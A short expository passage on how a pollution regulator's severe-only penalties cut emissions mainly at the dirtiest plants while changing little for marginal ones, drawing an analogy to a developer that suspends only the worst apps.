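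The reduction in pollution came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so a plant slightly over it had less to fear from an honest report. If a developer suspends only the very worst apps, better audits will probably improve those apps but change a mediocre homework helper very little.
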